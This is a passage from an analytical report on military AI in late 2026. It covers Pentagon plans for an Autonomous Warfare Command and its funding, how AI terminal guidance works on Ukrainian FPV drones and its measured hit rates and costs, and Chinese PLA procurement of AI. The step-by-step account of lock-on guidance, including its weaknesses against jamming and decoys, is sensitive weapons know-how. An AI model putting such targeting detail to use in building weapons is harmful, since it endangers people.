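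The claims for logistics have a similar weakness. Defense One reports that the Pentagon now uses Maven for supply chains, force readiness and budgeting as well as for targets. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, which Stanley's office can cite as a simplification. That may well save money, but it is a count of software products, not of dollars, repair hours or working aircraft. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter a great deal in logistics, but the best American figures are about air strikes, which is awkward for their argument.

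The poor condition of the military's data may be one reason. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, which is meant to supply the Army with trustworthy AI, said the Army's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". Software that predicts when an engine will fail needs years of consistent maintenance records. An official on the Navy surface fleet's AI task force said the Navy was recording only tiny percentages of the data its warships produce.

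### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's remedy for scattered drone programmes is the Autonomous Warfare Command. An ordinary combatant command directs forces equipped by the Army, Navy and other services. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the new command is also to have "service-like authorities" over buying and deploying autonomous systems. With such powers, Replicator might not have had to depend on the services' money and contracts.

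The idea predates his speech of 30 September. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in its annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability, when the command should be able to begin limited operations. The team designing the command has until 31 December to confer with Congress about its powers and until 7 January to propose a commander. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo suggests that Hegseth can delegate powers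 he already has if Congress does not pass any.

The funding is less certain than the timetable. In October, Hegseth said he wanted about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. ExecutiveGov gives the breakdown of a $53.6 billion request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
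| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion is specifically for autonomy, although some of the systems in the other rows will have it too. The request is still an enormous increase. Senator Joni Ernst said in a hearing that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, had $225 million in fiscal year 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

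Congress has not agreed to provide the money. The House passed a budget resolution with a total of $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, while the Senate had stalled as of October. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers for the next Congress, which makes a party-line bill to fund the Pentagon much less likely after January.

In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a smaller amount, $6.2 billion, in the regular budget for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is less than an eighth of what the Pentagon requested, and it is only a committee proposal.

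Hegseth calls the $50 billion a one-time investment. The committee argues that progress depends on steady funding and that one-time infusions are not enough. The committee has the better argument when it comes to drones, because armies lose them quickly and have to keep buying parts, training pilots and updating software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the reconciliation money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding. Giving up those weapons would be a stronger sign of commitment to this strategy than asking for extra money.

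The same reconciliation request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, nearly as much as it includes for drones. The infrastructure money could also support the race to build frontier AI.

### Eight barriers, and which survive a major war

Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups. He uses autonomous drones as his main case and asks what would happen to each barrier in an all-out war with a rival such as China.

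| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for the best models | Smaller, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Gives way after early trouble |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Mostly falls |
| Political obstacles | Lawmakers protect old ships that provide jobs | Among the first to fall |
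| Industrial challenges | American drone makers lack alternatives to Chinese parts | Largely remains |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter took seven years from contract to clearance | Faster, but a minimum standard remains |
| Integration | Units need training, spare parts and radio frequencies | Largely remains |
| Oversight | People must approve the use of force | Partly remains |

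Steckler saw the cultural barrier himself. Starting in 2014, the Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing surveillance drone, the Shadow, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, partly because it promoted officers who reported success. In 2021, it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. The Shadow shows that a military can be slow to give up technology that doesn't work, as well as resistant to new technology, as Horowitz's theory predicts.

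The industrial barrier is the hardest to overcome in wartime because Congress could approve funding within a week, but there might still be no motors to buy. The United States relies on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on its way to controlling the market for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons are not allowed to contain Chinese components. Factory workers in the United States also earn about ten times as much as those in Ukraine.

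Integrating a weapon is slow even when the weapon is proven and the army is highly motivated. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. Drones that steer themselves would need fewer skilled pilots, but they would still need mechanics, mission planners and commanders who know how to use them.

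Steckler concludes that what the military builds, tests and trains with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one. He relies on case studies and interviews and doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes, so the ranking is a judgement. LUCAS is a partial exception, since the military got it into combat quickly during a limited war. Software also avoids some of the barriers, which helps explain why Maven spread while Replicator fell short.

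Better general-purpose models would mainly help with the technical barrier, but even there the difficulty is often fitting existing models onto a small, cheap drone. They would do much less to address reliance on Chinese batteries or a shortage of trained units, the problems Steckler expects to persist after a war starts.

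## What does the war in Ukraine show about the advantage AI gives?

Ukraine built roughly two million drones in 2024, so its war with Russia is a far better test of what AI adds to a cheap weapon than any American programme so far. Guidance software makes small attack drones hit more often, mainly because a drone that steers itself can keep going when jamming cuts its radio link. The size of the gain is uncertain, and drones came to dominate the battlefield mostly without AI.

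### How a drone steers itself to a target

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself on impact. Its pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles. Without AI, the pilot has to steer by radio all the way to the target, and the last few hundred metres are the hardest. Kateryna Bondar explains why in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for which she interviewed dozens of officials and drone makers. Portable jammers block radio within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal, and delays of two or three seconds make a moving truck very hard to hit.

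Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, an attack goes like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code that enables the targeting function, then flies the drone towards the front by video.
2. If the screen shows heavy jamming on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.
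3. The pilot looks for a target in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on to it.
4. The onboard computer takes over the flying. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.
5. If the link fails, the drone carries on to the target alone.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does the same job with two algorithms, one that tracks the target from frame to frame and one that flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves.

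A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched the company test its drone in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot locked on to an old car an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software handles about the last 500 metres. The test shows that the basic function works, but the conditions were easy because nobody was trying to hide the car.

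### Where the guidance fails

The software relies only on a camera picture, so anything that spoils the picture, such as fog, rain, snow or darkness, can defeat it. Many FPV drones also still send analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution. Both armies also use smokescreens, inflatable tanks and cloaks that hide a soldier's heat from thermal cameras. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

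Similar-looking objects are a harder problem for target recognition than bad weather. A wrecked tank looks much like a working one, and both armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Bondar writes that AI counters decoys that deceive the human eye, but she also lists decoys among the main things that confuse target recognition. Both are probably true at different times, because developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its tricks.

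Targeting software's errors matter less when a person checks the target, because a pilot can ignore a box drawn around a haystack. But in the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike in July 2026, nobody seems to have corrected the drone's final choice. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) states that the drone chose its own target, while the *New York Times* found only that it appeared to.

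### How good is the hit-rate evidence?

At the front in Ukraine, autonomous navigation raises the rate at which drones successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to Bondar's study for CSIS. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, made a much larger claim to NPR, that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". Other writers, including Steckler, repeat the CSIS figures, but they all come from Bondar's study.

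Several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but she did not get them from a trial or from military records, and companies that sell guidance have a reason to endorse them. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but perhaps not where it would do the most damage. The study also doesn't compare guided and unguided drones on the same missions, so differences in weather, targets and jamming may account for some of the gap.

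The baseline success rate matters just as much. Bondar's interviewees said cheap FPV missions mostly succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. Raising the rate to 75% multiplies the number of hits by five if the baseline is 15%, but does not quite double it if the baseline is 40%.

One pilot team kept records. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that 43% of sorties hit during his six months on an FPV team in the Donbas. He counted a hit only if the drone struck the intended target and its charge exploded, which is a stricter standard than coming within a reasonable radius. The rate falls to between 20 and 30% if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference.

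Jajcay's list of failures allows a rough estimate of what guidance could have added. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. That leaves about 63%, of which about 68% hit (43 ÷ 63). If software had saved every drone lost to radio interference, and those drones had then hit as often as the others, the overall hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%.

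This estimate overstates the benefit of guidance because the software cannot lock on if jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, but it also leaves out some ordinary misses that guidance would prevent. Guidance cannot fix a charge that fails to explode, which happened on about 10% of sorties, or a fault that prevents takeoff, which a quarter of the drones had.

A hit rate of around 70% is therefore believable for a guided drone whose pilot has already found a target, but a fivefold improvement is much less so, at least for a competent team. Jajcay's numbers come from one team in one sector, but he counted sorties, and nobody did that for the better-known figures.

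### What does a hit cost?

The average cost per hit is the cost of a sortie divided by the hit rate. Suppose that an ordinary drone costs $500 and a guided one $600. These prices are illustrative but plausible. Jajcay puts the materiel for one sortie at about $500, and CSIS gives $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module. Steckler, writing more than a year later, gives $300, so the table includes that price too.

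| Case (illustrative prices) | Cost per sortie | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, CSIS midpoint | $500 | 15% | about $3,300 |
| Guided, CSIS midpoint | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| Unguided, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | about $1,160 |
| Guided, Jajcay's team with no radio losses | $600 | 68% | about $880 |
| The same with a $300 module | $800 | 68% | about $1,180 |

Guidance cuts the cost of a hit by three-quarters using the CSIS rates. Using Jajcay's rates, it saves about a quarter if the module is cheap and nothing if the module costs $300. These estimates exclude the cost of the crew and the reconnaissance drone that found the target, and a hit may only damage a vehicle.

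The calculations also depend on the assumption that an FPV drone is the right weapon. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and he could not remember any target that was out of mortar range.

For an army as short of people as Ukraine's, the training time that AI guidance saves may matter more than the few hundred dollars it saves per hit. The basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, and becoming highly proficient can take months. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day.

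### Delta and the supply of footage

An attack drone is of little use until someone finds a target for it. Ukraine does much of this work with Delta, its battle-management system, which takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day. Delta shows enemy positions on a digital map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet.

AI does part of the sorting. Delta's video service, VEZHA, ranks live drone feeds by how much is happening in them, so that analysts spend less time watching empty fields. The VEZHA team also runs recognition software on the footage that people find hardest to interpret, such as blurred pictures from high altitude. When Bondar wrote, human operators still did most of the identifying and logging of what the drones filmed.

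Her most specific results are for Zvook, a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres and uses AI to recognise drones, helicopters and cruise missiles by their sound. Each station costs around $500. A detection typically reaches Delta within 12 seconds, and the false-positive rate is 1.6%. Many Ukrainian radars can stay switched off until Zvook gives a warning, which makes them harder for Russia to find and attack.

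The data behind these models goes out of date quickly. In 2022, a volunteer team called Avengers, now part of the Delta project, trained its first models on video from cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped driving past the cameras, and the models lost much of their value. The team turned to drone footage and wrote common rules for labelling it. It also set aside test pictures, including some of tanks in bushes and under nets, to check whether a model still recognises tanks that their crews have tried to hide.

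Avengers found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. This supports fielding existing AI, since an army can build small models without waiting for the frontier to advance. But it needs the footage to train them, and foreign companies now want that footage too. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of it.

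Ukrainian brigades also fly interceptor drones against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers. Terminal guidance ought to help, because a human pilot has very little time to correct course when two aircraft approach each other head-on, but there is less evidence that it does than there is for ground targets. The Fourth Law's software can recognise flying objects, and the company told CSIS that it wanted to build sentry drones that would take off by themselves and ram incoming FPVs. Meanwhile, Russia is using faster aircraft. On 28 August 2026 it launched 96 strike drones, 70% of them with jet engines, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026).

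### How autonomous are the drones in late 2026?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. There seems to be no comparable public count for 2026, but the technology has spread. Dozens of Ukrainian units now use The Fourth Law's drone. In October, UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* reported that another manufacturer had put an AI-guided FPV drone on sale after two brigades tried it in combat. A person still approves the target with both drones.

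Who chooses the target is less clear for the Hornet, a longer-range drone from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Rob Lee, an analyst at the think tank FPRI, says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that the operator tells the software what kind of target to look for, and it draws boxes around candidates as the drone flies, though some are false positives. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes gives a different account in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto targets as they find them.

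The Hornet is semi-autonomous if an operator picks one of the boxes and autonomous if nobody does. Both accounts could be accurate, since units may use it either way.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September described partial autonomy, in which an operator guides a drone to the right area and the drone then searches for the target by itself. He does not expect operators to disappear soon, and points out that a drone that makes a mistake during a 200-kilometre flight could threaten friendly troops or civilians.

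Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025, but in later research she concluded that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. True swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves, are still immature. The head of The Fourth Law, who would profit from selling swarms, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

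### How much of the advantage comes from AI?

Drones were causing most of the casualties in this war before many of them carried AI. Jajcay thinks the estimate that drones cause 60 to 70% of casualties is broadly accurate, and AI-guided models were a tiny share of all drones when he served. Ukraine did have large numbers of drones, and its own factories made more than 1.5 million first-person-view (FPV) models in 2024.

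Drones can also defeat jamming without AI, by trailing a fibre-optic cable. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and the cable could snag on obstacles or tangle if the pilot circled back. If a $100 module reliably raised hit rates to 75%, it would be odd for units to accept these drawbacks. Unlike lock-on software, cable does give the pilot a clear picture throughout the flight, so the pilot can search for a target inside a jammed area. Even so, the National Guard's choice suggests that AI guidance is less dependable in practice than the CSIS figures imply.

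Skill is another large part of the explanation. By Bondar's figures, the best pilots flying without AI succeed about three times as often as ordinary ones. AI guidance probably helps the weakest pilots most, so it partly substitutes for training.

AI probably matters most at distances that cable cannot reach. Hornets cost less than $5,000 each and hit Russian supply trucks 50 to 100 kilometres or more behind the front. Lee considers strikes at this depth the most important development of the six months before May 2026. He also mentions a big increase in drone numbers, Starlink satellite links, a cold winter that slowed Russian infantry, and new corps headquarters that coordinate brigades better.

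An analyst quoted by the London defence think tank RUSI, in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, attributes some of Ukraine's improvement to drones but much more to combining them better with infantry and artillery. If the analyst is right, AI accounts for only part of the drones' smaller share of the improvement. This is roughly what Horowitz's theory would predict.

### How long did an edge last?

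Russia has usually found ways to counter new Ukrainian weapons. American HIMARS rockets were once almost the only way for Ukraine to hit targets well behind the front, but Russia learned to jam them and shoot them down. Russia also took an early lead in fibre-optic drones while senior Ukrainians dismissed them as low-tech. By July 2025, Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, according to a Ukrainian serviceman cited by the Institute for the Study of War. Soldiers there had to carry supplies forward on foot.

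In 2025, some observers thought Russia had caught up in drones, or at least narrowed the gap. Lee says Ukraine regained a clear advantage over the five or six months to May 2026, partly by attacking Russian supply roads in turn. Russia has responded by moving its fuel stores further back and trying harder to jam Starlink. The balance therefore moved towards Russia and back in less than a year and a half.

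CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes its software much slower to reverse-engineer. However, Russia can also write its own drone software, and it gets Nvidia computers for its drones through grey-market suppliers. Any one piece of software is therefore unlikely to give either side a long lead.

The ability to keep updating a system may give a longer-lasting advantage than the system itself. Zvook's developers need about a week of recordings before their system can learn the sound of a new Russian drone. Lee thinks Ukraine benefits from engineers who work directly with front-line units and change the product at once, whereas Russia's defence industry is centralised and slower to adapt. Ukraine's advantage here comes more from adopting technology than from inventing it, and Russia has found this harder to match than any single drone.

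### What might not apply in a war over Taiwan

Drones would probably need terminal guidance in a war over Taiwan too, because China and the United States would both jam heavily. Lock-on might even work better against a ship than against a truck in a line of trees. But the Ukrainian hit rates and prices would not apply. Jajcay's pilots worked up to 10 kilometres from their targets, and the Taiwan Strait is more than 100 kilometres wide. Small FPVs could attack troops coming ashore, but their 1.5-kilogram charges would do little to a large ship. The Ukrainian FP2, which carries a 100-kilogram warhead, is nearer to what defenders would need, and Lee roughly estimates that it costs $40,000 to $50,000.

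Lee doubts that future wars will necessarily involve the same positional fighting, in which infantry hide underground for months along a front that barely moves. Such a front suits small drones because their crews can stay close to it and learn the terrain. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues that over-reliance on drones is causing Ukraine significant problems and that Western armed forces should not try to copy its approach. Jajcay thinks NATO armies should spend first on mortars and then on better-made guided munitions.

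Training data would also be scarce. Ukrainian developers have years of footage of Russian vehicles under fire, but nobody has anything similar for Chinese landing ships. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images would also have few landmarks over open water. An executive at an American maker of unmanned ships told Steckler that such vessels still detect whales less reliably than people do, because there is so little training data.

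Ukraine has also had more than four years to improve its drones in combat. In a short war over Taiwan, the two sides would fight mostly with the software they had at the start. In a longer one, the defenders would need replacement drones, and Ukraine's manufacturers have already had to work around Chinese bans on selling them key drone and electronic parts.

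## How is China building AI into its military?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI in nearly every part of their work and have funded many small AI projects, but there is much less public evidence that their units use the results. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has nothing like Ukraine's sortie records or the American target counts from Iran. Outsiders have to rely mostly on doctrine, tenders and contracts.

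### Intelligentized warfare and system destruction

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives the PLA modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them with networks and data, which help commanders direct precise strikes and fight in space and cyberspace. Intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies. The Chinese military calls the result intelligentized warfare, in which command, sensing and weapons all use AI.

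In a 2017 speech to the Communist Party's congress, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, although he expected it only to finish basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) traces the idea through later official documents. China's 2019 defence white paper noted the PLA's growing attention to "intelligence" in warfare, and the next five-year plan told the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Part of the appeal of intelligentization is the chance to overtake competitors, which Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, called a "rare opportunity".

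The PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are deliberately vague. Its theory of how to defeat an enemy is clearer. The Pentagon believes China's main theory is "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy by striking the communication networks, sensors and command posts that let its forces work together.

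Suppose an American destroyer near Taiwan is firing at ships beyond its own radar's range, using positions that a patrol aircraft sends through a satellite. China could try to sink the destroyer, or it could jam the satellite link so that the crew no longer knows where to aim. If twenty ships use the same link, the link is a better target than any one ship.

Working out which link in an enemy's system matters is hard because the answer may change within hours, and the PLA wants AI to do much of this work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps to find the weak points in an enemy's system so that forces can strike them quickly. But relying on networked AI would also give the PLA's enemies more links to attack.

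### What the PLA has asked for

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were aimed at companies that had not worked for the military before.

Most of the targeting requests are for help finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few are for judging damage after a strike. Many concern the sea and space, where the United States is strongest. The PLA wants software that can recognise a submarine from sonar recordings, combine sightings of a ship from several sensors, or calculate a satellite's orbit. One request is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

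The PLA has also requested AI for uses that have little to do with hitting targets. It wants to predict social unrest from news, social media and business data. It has asked for a library of material for deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) in at least ten languages, and for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.

The budgets are mostly small, the deadlines are often only three to six months, and none of the requests is for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely, but they cannot tell whether units adopted anything these projects produced.

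The figure of 9,000 is also broad, covering anything that supports AI or autonomy, including data collection and smart manufacturing. Some requests for satellite-tracking "algorithms" may involve only ordinary orbital mechanics. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so its interpretations of them are hard to check.

### What it has bought

Contracts are better evidence than requests because the PLA has committed money to them. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly twice that total on small drones through Drone Dominance alone, but the Chinese figures leave out classified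 contracts, so the comparison doesn't show that China spends less.

McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts.

| Supplier | Known value of contracts | Average contract | Example of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 | Processing and merging data |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 | Translating speech |
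| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 | Modelling swarms of underwater drones |

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations are companies that report no state ownership, though some almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. These companies won more contracts than either of the other groups, but the large contracts still go mainly to state-owned companies. Among the state-owned companies, China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, drones and swarming software, won the most contracts, with 90.

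PLA purchases are growing. Award notices rose 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which does not match their counts.) An earlier CSET study found 343 contracts for AI equipment in 2020, but it used a different sample that included purchases by state-owned arms companies, so it is a poor baseline for measuring growth.

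FPRI cites the 2,857 contracts as evidence that China has a "whole-of-nation diffusion model", in which the military adopts commercial AI and then expands its use through further contracts and training. The contracts support the claim that commercial technology is reaching the PLA, but not that it is being used at scale. Buying a $170,000 translation system is much easier than getting every unit to use one, as the Pentagon's experience with Replicator suggests.

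### DeepSeek and other general-purpose models

The PLA also wants the general-purpose models that Chinese companies have released. A Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned models from DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank cited in the report, found that such tenders became more frequent during the year.

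In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published further procurement records. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. Other uses ranged from training for cyberattacks to writing medical records. The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of the AI company Zhipu, most recently in August, though nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

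Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The PLA has explored running several of them on isolated networks for software development and AI agents. A company that has released an open model can't easily monitor how the military uses it or withdraw it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would therefore be unlikely in the same form in China, even if a Chinese company were willing to refuse its government.

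American developers also contribute to Chinese military AI unintentionally. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. The PLA can therefore benefit from the American frontier race without funding it.

### What is actually in use?

China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. The ground formation included robotic "wolves". The parade showed that the hardware exists, but it didn't test whether the vehicles can find a target, resist jamming or work with other units.

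| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Parade | Autonomous combat aircraft | China has built at least a few |
| Tender | Servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen | Part of the PLA wants them |
| Contract | Software for translating speech | The PLA has paid a supplier |
| Reported use | Generative AI in influence campaigns aimed at Taiwan | China uses it, though not in combat |

The clearest case of routine use is therefore propaganda. China may well have fielded more, since the PLA keeps its capabilities secret and the public contracts exclude classified work. But no publicly known Chinese system is comparable to Maven, which has known users and has been used in war.

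The latest official American assessment is the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), issued on 23 December 2025. In passages quoted by Deseret News (2026), the Pentagon believes that China is making steady progress and that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon also thinks China has been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

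These judgements concern China's overall military power and its progress in AI, not the use of AI in ordinary units. They are also getting old. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* says the assessment covers developments only up to the start of 2025, and most of the known DeepSeek tenders came after that.

### Obstacles that Chinese experts describe

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, published from 2020 to 2022, and found 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them. Most of the other authors worked for the defence industry or civilian universities, so the articles only partly reflect the views of officers.

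Chinese writers on military AI often complain about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy write that the military keeps some of its records on paper and seldom digitises them. Different parts of the PLA have trouble sharing the data they have. Exercises produce some training data, but they are smaller and less intense than combat, so a model that works well in an exercise may fail in a war. The US Army also has scattered and unlabelled data, but American forces can draw on data from recent wars.

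Some proposed solutions would reduce the need for data by training models on small samples, adapting models from similar problems or creating artificial data in simulations. Other authors want help from commercial companies. These methods may work for recognising a ship in a photograph, but it is harder to see how they could teach a model to predict what an American commander would do under attack.

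Testing is another obstacle. No military can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter, and several authors say the PLA also lacks common testing standards. The PLA would have to test a drone alone and again as part of a swarm, where the drones constantly exchange data. One article describes development under "scattered and chaotic conditions", which could leave the PLA with systems that don't work together.

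The authors also have doubts about trusting AI. Some expect commanders to ignore recommendations that a system can't explain. Others worry that commanders will rely on AI too much, or that it will attack civilians or Chinese forces, or escalate a conflict. Bresnick points out that these doubts contradict some American accounts in which China has few of them.

These articles are several years old, and their authors may not have known about secret programmes. Openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, which makes the complaints they did publish more credible. Later evidence suggests that at least the data problem remained, since many of the requests from 2023 and 2024 are for software to combine information from different sensors.

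### Commanders and the Party

Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA has little confidence in its officers' ability to make decisions, a workforce problem that Bresnick's study leaves out. The PLA hopes decision-support systems will compensate. These systems could help an inexperienced commander who has too much information and too little time. But an officer with poor judgement may also fail to notice when the software is wrong.

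Political upheaval could leave the PLA with fewer experienced commanders. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes extensive purges of military leaders and continuing investigations in the armed forces and the defence industry. The Pentagon still found that the PLA was making progress, so the purges have not stopped its modernisation.

The Communist Party also wants to control military decisions. PLA commanders share authority with political officers. A decision-support system that brings information to a central headquarters could let senior leaders direct more of a battle themselves. But central control depends on communications that an enemy would try to cut. If the links fail, either troops at the front have to make the decisions or the weapons have to operate autonomously.

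Chinese experts disagree about how to deal with this problem. Some want drones with more autonomy, while others want networks that are harder to disrupt. Better networks would suit the Party, but Ukraine's experience suggests that China could not rely on them alone.

### Did China choose adoption over AGI?

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the two countries have different goals, with the United States racing towards AGI and China putting "good enough" AI to work throughout its economy. The paper uses data from as late as April 2026.

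The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, not for building AGI. In 2025, Webster found little public evidence that the Chinese state treated an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat requiring extreme measures. He thinks the Party sees AGI as a possible danger to its own power, and that this discourages Chinese technologists from promoting it.

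China's spending also fits Graylin's account. China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of its existing ones are reportedly unused. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any. A government racing to AGI would be unlikely to keep these chips from its own laboratories.

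Each of these facts has another possible explanation, though. American export controls limit the chips China can buy, so low spending may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Beijing may have restricted H200 purchases to help Chinese chipmakers, which would leave it better prepared for a longer race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the Pentagon's view that smuggling networks have probably helped companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei get American chips. Those companies evidently wanted more computing power than they could get legally.

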